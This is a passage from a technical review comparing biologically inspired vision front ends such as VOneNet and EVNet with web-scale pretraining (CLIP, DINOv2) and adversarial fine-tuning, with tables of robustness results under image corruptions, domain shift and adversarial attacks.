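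Noise could protect a network by disrupting the attack or by changing what the later layers learn. To separate these effects, the group trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off during the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its added robustness, so most of the protection comes from the trained weights. The later layers have to classify images from unreliable inputs, so they plausibly learn to ignore small changes in those inputs, whether random or deliberate. Where the noise enters also seems to matter, because the training method for corruptions that scored only 17.3% under attack used noise too, but added it to the images.

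These results weaken the idea behind the project. The VOneBlock predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, but the two versions differ by 30 points in accuracy under attack, so resemblance to V1, at least by this measure, is not enough to make a network robust. Dapello and colleagues acknowledged this and called the relationship "far from resolved".

### Which filters, and in what proportions

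The choice of filters has more influence on corruptions, where each kind of damage favours different ones. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, trained eight versions of the VOneBlock on Tiny ImageNet with ResNet18 as the back end. Averaging their results within each category of corruption gives these accuracies, in per cent, for the ordinary network and four of the versions:

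| Front end | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ResNet18) | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| Standard VOneBlock | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| Low frequencies only | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 |
| Middle frequencies only | 49.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 32.0 |
| High frequencies only | 54.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 |

Keeping only low frequencies nearly doubled accuracy on blurred images, which have already lost their fine detail, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 20 points. Keeping only the middle frequencies was the best compromise. It greatly improved accuracy in three categories and roughly matched the ordinary network on weather, but lowered accuracy on clean images by almost ten points. No version clearly beat the ordinary network in all four categories.

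Baidya and colleagues then averaged the outputs of all eight versions. This V1 ensemble was as accurate as a single ResNet18 on clean images and 38% more accurate, in relative terms, on corrupted ones. The absolute gain on corruptions was about 8 points, from 23.2% to 31.0%. But eight networks usually do better than one, whatever their front ends, so the fair baseline is an ensemble of eight ordinary ResNet18s, which the group also trained. That ensemble reached 25.3% on corruptions, which reduces the V1 ensemble's gain to about 6 points. The V1 ensemble was also again less accurate on clean images, at 59.3% against 62.9%.

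The group also tried to compress the ensemble through distillation, which trains a single network to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. A distilled VOneNet without noise was 13% more accurate on corrupted images than ResNet18, in relative terms. Neither an ordinary ResNet18 nor a VOneNet with noise improved much. The noise that protects against attacks therefore hindered learning from a better teacher model, which could be a drawback for anyone distilling a large model into a network of this kind.

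A front end could also help simply because it contains a wide range of Gabor filters, in which case the measurements from V1 would be unnecessary. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested this with a control similar to the shuffled recordings in the neural regularization experiments. One VOneBlock drew its filter settings from the measured distributions, and another drew them uniformly from the same range. Both had no noise and were followed by ResNet18 back ends trained on Tiny ImageNet.

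Accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions was 21.8% with uniform sampling and 23.9% with biological sampling, a relative drop of 8.72%. An ordinary ResNet18 scored 22.1%, so the whole gain depended on the biological proportions. The biological version was more accurate on every type of corruption and slightly more accurate on clean images. Its advantage seems to come from which filters most influence the later layers. In the uniform version, a group of high-frequency filters that the biological version lacks had a disproportionate influence.

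This evidence doesn't justify the word "necessary" in the title. Uniform sampling is only one alternative, and proportions tuned for robustness might match or beat the biological ones. The effect was also smaller on full ImageNet, where Dapello and colleagues found that uniform sampling lowered the score on corrupted images by 1.1 points and caused no measurable loss under attack.

### Adding the retina and thalamus

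*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) puts a model of the retina and thalamus in front of networks trained on Tiny ImageNet. With a ResNet18 back end, this front end raised accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 12.7%, the VOneBlock by 10.3%, and the two together by 18.1%. With VGG16, another convolutional network, the VOneBlock alone raised accuracy by only 2.8%, but the combination raised it by 20.7%.

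Piper and colleagues developed the combination into EVNet, short for Early Vision Network, and trained it on full ImageNet in 2025. Its subcortical stage begins with light adaptation:

x_LA = (x − x̄) / x̄

where x is a pixel value and x̄ is the mean over all pixels and colours in the image. A pixel of average brightness becomes 0, and one twice as bright becomes 1. Doubling the light on the whole scene changes nothing, because x and x̄ double together.

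Next come difference-of-Gaussians filters, which compare a small central spot with its wider surroundings:

w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − (k_s/k_c) · exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²)

Here r_c and r_s are the radii of the centre and the surround, and k_s/k_c is the strength of the surround relative to the centre. Three filters compare colours, such as red in the centre with green around it, and imitate the P cells of the retina and thalamus. A larger filter without colour imitates the M cells.

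Contrast normalization then damps the responses in parts of the image where contrast is high:

x_CN = x_DoG / (c₅₀ + √(x_DoG² ∗ w_CN))ⁿ

The symbol ∗ denotes convolution and w_CN is a Gaussian window, so the square root measures the strength of nearby responses. The constant c₅₀ limits the effect at low contrast, and n sets the effect's overall strength. The stage then adds noise and passes four channels to the VOneBlock, which adds more noise. The group calibrated the two sources so that the total noise was about the same as in a VOneNet.

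Piper and colleagues chose the settings to reproduce six measured properties of neurons in the thalamus, such as the size of the area that excites a cell. A search procedure minimized

Σ [log₂(Rᵢ / rᵢ)]²

where Rᵢ is a property of the model cell and rᵢ is the average in real cells. A value twice as large as it should be costs exactly as much as one half as large. No measure of robustness entered the search, so the front end was not fitted to the later tests. It wasn't a perfect copy of biology either. In the final P cells, the areas that excite and inhibit the cell were about 2.5 times too small.

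With a ResNet-50 back end, EVNet scored higher than both the ordinary network and VOneNet on noise, blur and digital damage. The largest gain over the ordinary network was on noise, from 29.2% to 39.6%. On weather, however, EVNet scored 30.6%, below both the ordinary network (36.1%) and VOneNet (32.6%), even though one of its stages is meant to adjust to light and contrast. Clean accuracy fell from the ordinary network's 75.4% to 70.4%.

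EVNet's gain of 4.8 points on domain shift came mostly from images that software had altered. It gained 13.0 points on photographs turned into pencil drawings and 5.9 on photographs turned into cartoons. On the two datasets collected from real artwork, it gained 2.7 points on ImageNet-R and lost 0.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, an average gain of about one point on natural distribution shift.

The gain under attack was much larger, but it depended heavily on the budget:

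| L∞ budget | ResNet-50 | EVNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

L1 and L2 attacks followed the same pattern. The 20.0-point gain that Piper and colleagues reported is an average over twelve attacks. It was 37.4 points over the six weaker attacks and about 2.5 over the six stronger ones. The choice of budgets can also change which defence looks best. In the earlier VOneNet tests, which used the same six weaker budgets, adversarial training scored 52.3%, slightly below EVNet's 53.8%. Over all twelve attacks, adversarial training led by 31.3% to 28.3%. These figures imply that adversarial training kept roughly 10% accuracy under the stronger attacks, and EVNet less than 3%.

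### Most of the added anatomy is dispensable

Piper and colleagues also removed parts of EVNet one at a time. To save computation, they used only the six weaker attacks, so the figures under attack are higher than in the main results.

| Version of EVNet | Clean | Weaker attacks | Corruptions | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.5% | 53.8% | 41.9% | 38.1% |
| Without P cells | 60.7% | 46.7% | 34.9% | 33.6% |
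| Without M cells | 70.3% | 54.0% | 42.2% | 38.2% |
| Without light adaptation | 69.8% | 55.1% | 40.4% | 37.4% |
| Without contrast normalization | 70.7% | 53.5% | 41.7% | 38.0% |
| Without subcortical noise | 72.6% | 48.5% | 41.9% | 37.4% |
| Without the VOneBlock | 71.6% | 51.8% | 42.7% | 38.2% |

Removing the whole model of V1 lowered accuracy under attack by only 2 points and slightly raised it on corrupted and clean images. Removing the M cells or contrast normalization also made almost no difference to accuracy, although either change made the front end markedly less similar to V1. Only the P cells were indispensable, but they carry all the colour and three of the four channels, so almost any network would be less accurate without them.

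Removing the subcortical noise lowered performance under attack by 5 points, even though the group turned up the noise in the VOneBlock to compensate. Noise added early therefore seems to protect better than the same total amount added later. But every version tested had some noise, so it is unclear how robust the EVNet filters would be without any. The earlier VOneNet experiment suggests that most of the gain under attack would disappear.

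The same comparison casts doubt on shape bias as a sign of robustness. When shape and texture conflicted, ResNet-50 followed shape in 18.8% of decisions, VOneNet in 31.6% and EVNet in 48.9%. Removing the P cells from EVNet raised its share to 77.8% but lowered its accuracy on clean images and on all three robustness averages.

### Attacking a network that contains noise

Because noise provides so much of the protection, evaluations need to rule out gradient masking. In a noisy network, the gradient of the loss differs on every run, so an attack that uses the gradient from a single run may step in a poor direction and fail.

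The noise must first let gradients through at all. In the expression R + √R · ε, the random number ε does not depend on the image, so an attacker can hold it fixed and differentiate the rest. A true Poisson count jumps between whole numbers and would block the gradient, and for this reason the VOneBlock uses a smooth approximation. The attacker then runs the network k times with fresh noise and averages the gradients:

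∇f ≈ (1/k) · (∇₁f + … + ∇ₖf)

The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so ten runs cut it to about a third. If accuracy keeps falling as k grows, the original attack was too weak. If it levels off, noisy gradients are probably no longer limiting the attack.

Dapello and colleagues used k = 10 gradients for their published results. A single gradient would have overstated VOneNet's robustness, since its accuracy at an L∞ budget of 1/255 was 36.4% with one gradient and 30.3% with ten. On a sample of 500 images, raising k to 128 and tuning the step size lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 26.0%, still far above the ordinary network's 0.8%. Using 1,000 attack steps or several random starting points made little further difference. A different type of attack, run on a VOneNet with its noise switched off, gave nearly the same result as projected gradient descent.

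Piper and colleagues also averaged ten gradients, and found that averaging 64 lowered accuracy only marginally. Adding steps stopped helping the attack after about 32. Larger perturbation budgets always lowered EVNet's accuracy, and the largest reduced it to zero, as they should if the gradients are usable. These checks make severe gradient masking unlikely, but they all used projected gradient descent. Attacks that need no gradients, or that transfer from another network, could reveal weaknesses that more averaging would miss. It is therefore clearer that EVNet gains robustness than exactly how much it gains.

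### The back ends tried so far

All the back ends in these experiments are convolutional. Dapello and colleagues used ResNet-50, CORnet-S and AlexNet, and the Tiny ImageNet experiments used ResNet18 and VGG16. Piper and colleagues tested EVNet's front end with ResNet-50, CORnet-Z and EfficientNet-B0, a compact network designed by automated search. Their results allow a limited test of whether the gains shrink as the baseline improves. In the table, the columns after the first give the change in percentage points from adding the front end.

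| Back end | Clean accuracy without it | Clean | Weaker attacks | Corruptions | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-Z | 53.2% | −8.5 | +13.5 | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.1% | −6.7 | +24.7 | +3.8 | +4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | −5.0 | +37.4 | +2.8 | +4.8 |

As baseline accuracy rose, the front end's gain under attack grew, its gain on corruptions stayed about the same, and the loss in clean accuracy shrank. Three networks with different designs can't establish a trend, but the result suggests that a better architecture doesn't make the front end redundant. All three were trained on the same images, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the training data improves.

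It also leaves open how the VOneBlock would affect transformers. The VOneBlock fits into a convolutional network because it produces the same kind of spatial map as the layers it replaces. A vision transformer works on patches, so researchers have to find another way to connect it.

### What better training leaves of the gain

The PRIME experiment by Piper and colleagues is this line of work's most useful evidence on whether a front end still helps a better-trained model.

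| Model | Clean | Under attack | Corruptions | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 8.3% | 39.1% | 33.3% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 28.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% |
| ResNet-50 + PRIME | 76.0% | 14.3% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| VOneNet + PRIME | 74.0% | 28.7% | 53.4% | 44.3% |
| EVNet + PRIME | 72.0% | 30.7% | 53.2% | 44.2% |

With PRIME, the EVNet front end still adds 16.4 points under attack, but only 0.6 on corruptions and 1.4 on domain shift. PRIME alone adds 13.5 points on corruptions and 9.5 on domain shift. It also slightly improves clean accuracy, whereas the front end lowers it by 4 points even with PRIME.

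EVNet with PRIME has the highest average score, 6.2 points above ResNet-50 with PRIME, and almost 90% of that advantage comes from its scores under attack. Piper and colleagues describe the combination as synergistic, but the combined gains are smaller than the sum of the separate ones. On corruptions, for example, the front end adds 2.8 points alone and PRIME adds 13.5, but together they add 14.1 rather than 16.3. The network learns some of the same things from both methods. When PRIME is already in use, adding the subcortical stage to VOneNet raises the score under attack by 2 points, leaves the other two test scores unchanged, and lowers accuracy on clean images by another 2 points.

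This gives some idea of what to expect from web-scale pretraining. PRIME exposes a network to distorted images, and so does pretraining on hundreds of millions of web pictures, many of them blurry, heavily compressed or hand-drawn. If PRIME's artificial distortions already provide most of the front end's benefit on corruptions and domain shift, web pretraining may well provide the rest. The front end's gain under adversarial attack should hold up better, because neither PRIME nor the web supplies adversarial images.

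The experiment doesn't prove this, because PRIME is an imperfect substitute for web data. PRIME was designed to improve robustness to corruptions, so it may reduce the front end's gain on them more than ordinary web images would. But real paintings and sketches could reduce the gain on domain shift more than PRIME does. The models with PRIME also trained for 50 extra epochs (passes through the data). Each comparison with and without the front end is still fair, but longer training could explain part of the drop in the gains.

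The result could also change with a larger network, which might learn to compensate for the front end's noise and missing detail, or might lose more than ResNet-50 did because it could have used that detail. The 16.4-point gain under attack comes almost entirely from small perturbation budgets. Even if all of it carried over, the front end would have to compete with adversarial training of equally large models.

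## What large-scale pretraining achieved without biology

Web-scale pretraining has removed many of the errors on sketches, paintings and damaged photographs that biological priors were meant to correct, but it has done almost nothing to protect models against adversarial attacks. A biologically inspired front end or a brain-based loss can help such a model only where errors remain. How much they can help depends on the kind of image change, and on whether the model can handle unfamiliar images or has simply seen similar ones in training.

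### CLIP and natural distribution shift

OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training makes an image's embedding similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. To classify an image x, the user writes a sentence t_k for each class k, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model picks the class with the highest score

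f_k(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k))

Here φ is the image network, ψ is the text network, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The CLIP models lost only about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, and they also lost less on many other natural distribution shifts. Before CLIP, years of work on training methods had brought no such improvement on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

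CLIP was still far from solving these tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, give these scores for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, a ViT with 32-pixel patches:

| Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 56.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3% |
| ObjectNet | 44.1% |
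| ImageNet-A | 31.4% |

ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which makes it easier and helps explain why its score is the highest.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested what made CLIP more robust. To isolate the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one ResNet-50 on these images with the captions, as in CLIP, and another with class labels. Both showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

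They then used a self-supervised method called SimCLR to train a vision transformer on 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using the text only to look up labels. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% over the shifted datasets. A CLIP model trained on the same photographs with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so language had contributed little.

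Training set size alone doesn't explain the robustness either, since earlier work had shown that randomly discarding training images lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Training on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's gave little or no effective robustness. That left the kind of images in the training set as the main cause. The Flickr models were far less accurate than OpenAI's, so applying this result to the full CLIP takes some extrapolation.

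The result gives some reason to doubt that a biological front end would improve robustness to natural shift. OpenAI had already found that architecture and model size did not affect CLIP's robustness in this sense, so a front end would have to succeed where more ordinary changes of architecture had made no difference.

### Had CLIP already seen the test?

Sketches are rare in ImageNet, but CLIP may have seen similar ones during training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near duplicates in LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those without a similar image in the collection.

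To test how much this mattered, the group removed every web image x that was closer to some test image t than anything in ImageNet was:

cos(φ(t), φ(x)) > max_z cos(φ(t), φ(z))

where z runs over ImageNet's training images. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of 201 million images. The accuracy of a newly trained CLIP model on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

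A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, pointed out that removing sketches that resemble the test images leaves many other drawings from which a model can learn what drawings look like in general. The researchers therefore set out to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, depending mainly on whether the image kept its fine texture. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these, then set the thresholds strictly enough that 98% of the validation images assigned to a style belonged to it.

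| Training set | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION without duplicates (200 million images) | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| The set pruned for all six tests in 2023 | 6.4% | 11.8% |

By the strict count, the pruned set from 2023 still contained about 12 million renditions, more than nine times the total number of images in ImageNet.

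The group then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million images that passed the strict test for natural photographs. This model did much worse on renditions. The group concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD [out-of-domain] generalization".

"Illusion" is too strong a word for the combined evidence. The strict filter used to make LAION-Natural removed ambiguous images as well as drawings, and the ambiguous images made up 64% of the collection. The group also found that models trained on one style had some ability with the other. Together, the two studies suggest that CLIP can recognize a sketched dog without training on a similar sketch, but only if its training included many other sketches. It may combine what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, a possibility the 2023 paper left open.

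How CLIP learned to classify drawings matters a great deal for testing biological priors, even if it makes little difference to someone who just wants to classify drawings. If a prior helps a network cope with a style it has never seen, a test on an ordinary web-scale model could miss the benefit, because the model has already seen millions of examples. A better test would be to train the same model on LAION-Natural with and without the prior and compare the two versions on renditions.

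### Corruptions are no longer unfamiliar

ImageNet-C has the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found examples of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that a model can handle damage it has never seen. Recent models' scores have also levelled off, which makes the models hard to tell apart.

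The group built a replacement from six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, each applied at five levels of intensity. The task has only 16 broad classes, such as dog or chair, so that people can do it too. The group tested a large vision transformer trained on LAION-2B, a still larger web collection, and then on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned it on ImageNet images with the same distortions to measure how much usable information the distorted images still contained.

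| Distortion | What it does | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces tiles with small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | rebuilds the image from bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | shifts image segments and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
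| Geometric shapes | covers the image with overlapping figures | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | pastes on patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The average score is 57.2% before fine-tuning and 87.7% after, a difference of about 30 points. The fine-tuned model may rely on cues that people would not use, so its score may overestimate what better generalization could achieve. The room for improvement also varies greatly between distortions. The checkerboard tests adaptation to local lighting, which animals do well and parts of the EVNet front end imitate, but the model already scores 88.2% on it without biological priors.

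Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each image. The best model and the best person did about equally well on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on the other three distortions. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the best model was chosen from 58 and the best person from only 19. Even so, human accuracy is no longer hard to match on most of these images. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models reach it in a humanlike way.

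In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about how models handle ordinary image damage. They tested four CLIP models and two versions of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on nine common edits, including JPEG compression, blur and brightness changes. They judged all six models generally non-robust.

That verdict concerns how far an image's embedding moves, which is different from how often a classifier errs. Let P(x, k) be image x after an edit of strength k, and let f be the network that produces the embedding, scaled to length one. The group used three measures:

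- R_cos = (1 − min cos(f(P(x, k₁)), f(P(x, k₂)))) / 2
- R_dist = max ‖f(P(x, k₁)) − f(P(x, k₂))‖ / 2
- R_radius = the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings for all strengths k

The minimum and maximum are taken over all pairs of strengths, including no edit. Each measure is 0 if the embedding never moves, and larger values mean less robustness. The first two carry the same information, because R_dist is the square root of R_cos. The group preferred the radius because it reaches 1 whenever the embeddings are spread so evenly that they cancel out. For three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle, for example, the radius is 1 but R_cos is only 0.75.

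These measures don't need labels, but they also don't count errors. An embedding can move far and still be closest to the correct class, while a slight move can put it closer to another. The measures also depend on the most extreme embeddings, whereas average accuracy weights every corruption strength equally. For example, CLIP's embeddings moved most under defocus blur, but its accuracy fell most under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. Liu and colleagues did find that, across images, accuracy fell roughly linearly with radius, so the radius is still a useful warning sign.

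The group also measured accuracy on ImageNet, using CLIP as a zero-shot classifier and DINOv2 with one trained layer on top. The table gives the drop in percentage points for some of the edits.

| Edit | Large CLIP (68.4% clean) | Largest DINOv2 (86.6% clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
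| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Average of all nine edits | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The DINOv2 classifier lost an average of 1.9 points, which hardly justifies calling it non-robust. In tests by Dapello and colleagues, a ResNet-50 lost about 37 points on ImageNet-C, although those corruptions differed in kind and strength. On Food101, whose 101 kinds of dish can be hard to tell apart, DINOv2 lost 4.8 points on average and 9.1 under frost. A biological prior could therefore still help on corrupted images when the classes differ only in detail.

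Scale had no consistent effect on embedding stability. Larger DINOv2 models had more stable embeddings than smaller ones, but larger CLIP models mostly had less stable embeddings. The study did not cover newer models, such as DINOv3 or Google's SigLIP 2.

Liu and colleagues also made CLIP's embeddings more stable by fine-tuning it on 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet images and JPEG-compressed copies of them. With f as the original network and f′ as the new one, the loss was

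L = −mean cos(f′(x), f′(P(x, k))) − λ · mean cos(f(x), f′(x))

The first term pulls each edited image towards its original, while the second keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. The method needs no brain recordings, so it is an easy baseline for neural fine-tuning.

### Scale alone does not stop attacks

Pretraining on 400 million images gave CLIP almost no protection against projected gradient descent attacks. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that these attacks cut its accuracy from 62.1% to 1.1% on ImageNet, from 55.0% to 0.8% on ImageNetV2 and from 65.3% to 6.1% on ImageNet-R.

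The main remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, which applies adversarial training to CLIP's already trained image network. Each training round attacks a batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. The two best-known methods differ in the loss they use, as Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*.

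TeCoA uses ImageNet's labels. For an image x of class y, its loss is

L_TeCoA = max_δ −log [exp(f_y(x + δ)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x + δ))]

where δ is the attack, limited to an L∞ budget ε, and f_k is the similarity between the image and the sentence for class k. The loss is small only if the attacked image still matches the sentence for its own class better than the others.

FARE needs neither labels nor text:

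L_FARE = max_δ ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

Here φ_orig is CLIP's original image network and φ is the network being trained. The loss trains φ to give the attacked image nearly the same embedding that φ_orig gives the clean image. The new network therefore stays compatible with CLIP's text network and can replace the old one in larger systems. FARE also works for models without a text network, such as DINO.

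Both methods reduce accuracy on clean images, TeCoA more than FARE. The table gives results from Zhu and colleagues under Carlini–Wagner, another gradient-based attack. Each cell shows accuracy on clean images, then under attack.

| Test set | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 87.4 / 1.6% | 62.1 / 37.9% | 79.4 / 33.9% |
| Food | 83.9 / 1.1% | 30.0 / 12.9% | 55.3 / 12.9% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 58.5 / 1.8% | 36.7 / 18.4% | 52.4 / 15.7% |
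| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 85.7 / 20.9% | 71.7 / 56.2% | 81.0 / 54.9% |
| Average of nine sets | 59.6 / 3.6% | 33.9 / 20.6% | 46.6 / 18.9% |

TeCoA loses more accuracy on clean images because it trains the network to separate ImageNet's classes and does nothing to preserve what CLIP had learned about others. FARE gives nearly the same protection and preserves more of what CLIP learned, so it is the stronger baseline for judging a biological prior on a general-purpose model. It still leaves much room for improvement, since average accuracy under attack after fine-tuning is less than a third of CLIP's original accuracy on clean images.

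On another task, adversarial fine-tuning caused no such loss. Croce and colleagues compared models' and people's judgments of which of two pictures is more similar to a third. A large CLIP model matched people's judgments 81.7% of the time on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Fine-tuning with FARE raised these figures to 87.2% and 65.4%, and TeCoA raised them to 89.1% and 74.9%. Better agreement with people is one benefit researchers hope to get from brain data, and here adversarial training alone produced it.

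TeCoA and FARE add a modest amount of adversarial training after a model's web-scale pretraining. Computing attacks throughout pretraining would take far more compute. Each attack step requires a pass forwards and backwards through the network, so training with ten attack steps takes about eleven times as much compute as ordinary training. That is feasible for ImageNet but a serious obstacle with hundreds of millions of images. Because both methods begin with a pretrained model, their results don't show how robust a model could become if it were trained on attacked images from the start.

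Other defences require no training. Zhu and colleagues' method, COLA, removes the part of an attacked image's embedding that lies outside the space spanned by the class descriptions. It then compares several crops of the image with several descriptions of each class. They report 50.0% accuracy on ImageNet under projected gradient descent, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. That result would be remarkable if it held against adaptive attacks, which target the defence itself, but Zhu and colleagues note that earlier test-time defences often failed under such attacks.

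### The dimensional argument

If hundreds of millions of images do not prevent adversarial examples, the cause may lie in what networks learn from them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that a network's idea of a cat covers vastly more images than a person's. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that it confidently assigns to that class:

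{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

To sample this set, they start from random noise and change the pixels until the network is at least 90% confident. They then estimate in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the number of pixel values and λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and D if it is equal in all of them.

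For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, the manifold had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class had about 10. At full resolution, CLIP's manifold had more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's figure was about the same for a sentence of random letters as for a meaningful one. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the researchers call the mismatch between the manifolds and real photographs exponential misalignment.

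They link the mismatch to attacks with a simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid of dimension d. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. As d grows, the first term shrinks to zero. For images of CIFAR-10's size, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50, so a random image lies much closer to the class "cat" when that class fills most of the space. In tests on 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional manifolds were more robust, but even the most robust were still exponentially misaligned.

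The geometric model doesn't fully explain real attacks. On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 permits a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, far less than 50. The model's starting points are also random noise, whereas attackers start from photographs.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figure comes from a collection of photographs, while the network's comes from a search for any image the network will accept. People still recognize a cat in a photograph after a faint change to any of its pixels, so the full set of images they would call a cat also varies in every direction. For CLIP, the researchers required a similarity of 0.6 to the sentence. Real photographs reach only about 0.3 for simple prompts, so CLIP scores the samples as better matches than ordinary photographs.

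The search still exposes a real failure, since networks confidently classify noise as a cat when no person would. The link to robustness across 18 networks is harder to interpret, because training could change both the dimension and the robustness without one causing the other. But the work suggests a test for biological priors. If a front end or brain-based loss makes a network's categories more humanlike, it should shrink the set of meaningless images that the network assigns to those categories and raise its accuracy under attack.

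### How much room is left

The errors that remain set an upper limit on what a prior could add, and a simpler method may remove many of them first.

| Kind of change | What models achieve without biology | Room left for a prior |
|---|---|---|
| Styles common on the web, such as sketches | CLIP far exceeds the ImageNet trend, even without close matches in training | Moderate: many errors remain on sketches, but more sketches in training may remove them |
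| Styles absent from training | CLIP trained only on natural photographs does markedly worse on renditions | Large, but only for a prior that works without examples of the style |
| New backgrounds and viewpoints | A small CLIP model scores 44.1% on ObjectNet and 63.4% on ImageNet | Moderate for small models |
| Common corruptions | The largest DINOv2 loses 1.9 points on average on ImageNet and 4.8 on Food101 | Small on ImageNet, larger for classes that differ only in detail |
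| Artificial distortions absent from the web | A large vision transformer averages 57.2%, or 87.7% after training on the same distortions | Up to about 30 points, very little of it for changes in local brightness |
| Adversarial attacks | CLIP falls from 62.1% to 1.1% on ImageNet; over nine other datasets, FARE averages 18.9% under attack | Very large, but a prior must compete with adversarial fine-tuning |

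## Whether scale makes vision models more humanlike

On many damaged or unusual images, the best web-scale models are now as accurate as people, but they may make different mistakes. If a model fails where people fail, its users can more easily predict which images will confuse it. Supporters of biological priors have hoped that these would make models more humanlike in this way as well as more robust, so it matters whether more data and larger models do so without such priors. Scale has made models' choices more like people's. Models' resemblance to recorded brain activity also increases with scale at first, but then levels off.

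### Making the same mistakes as people

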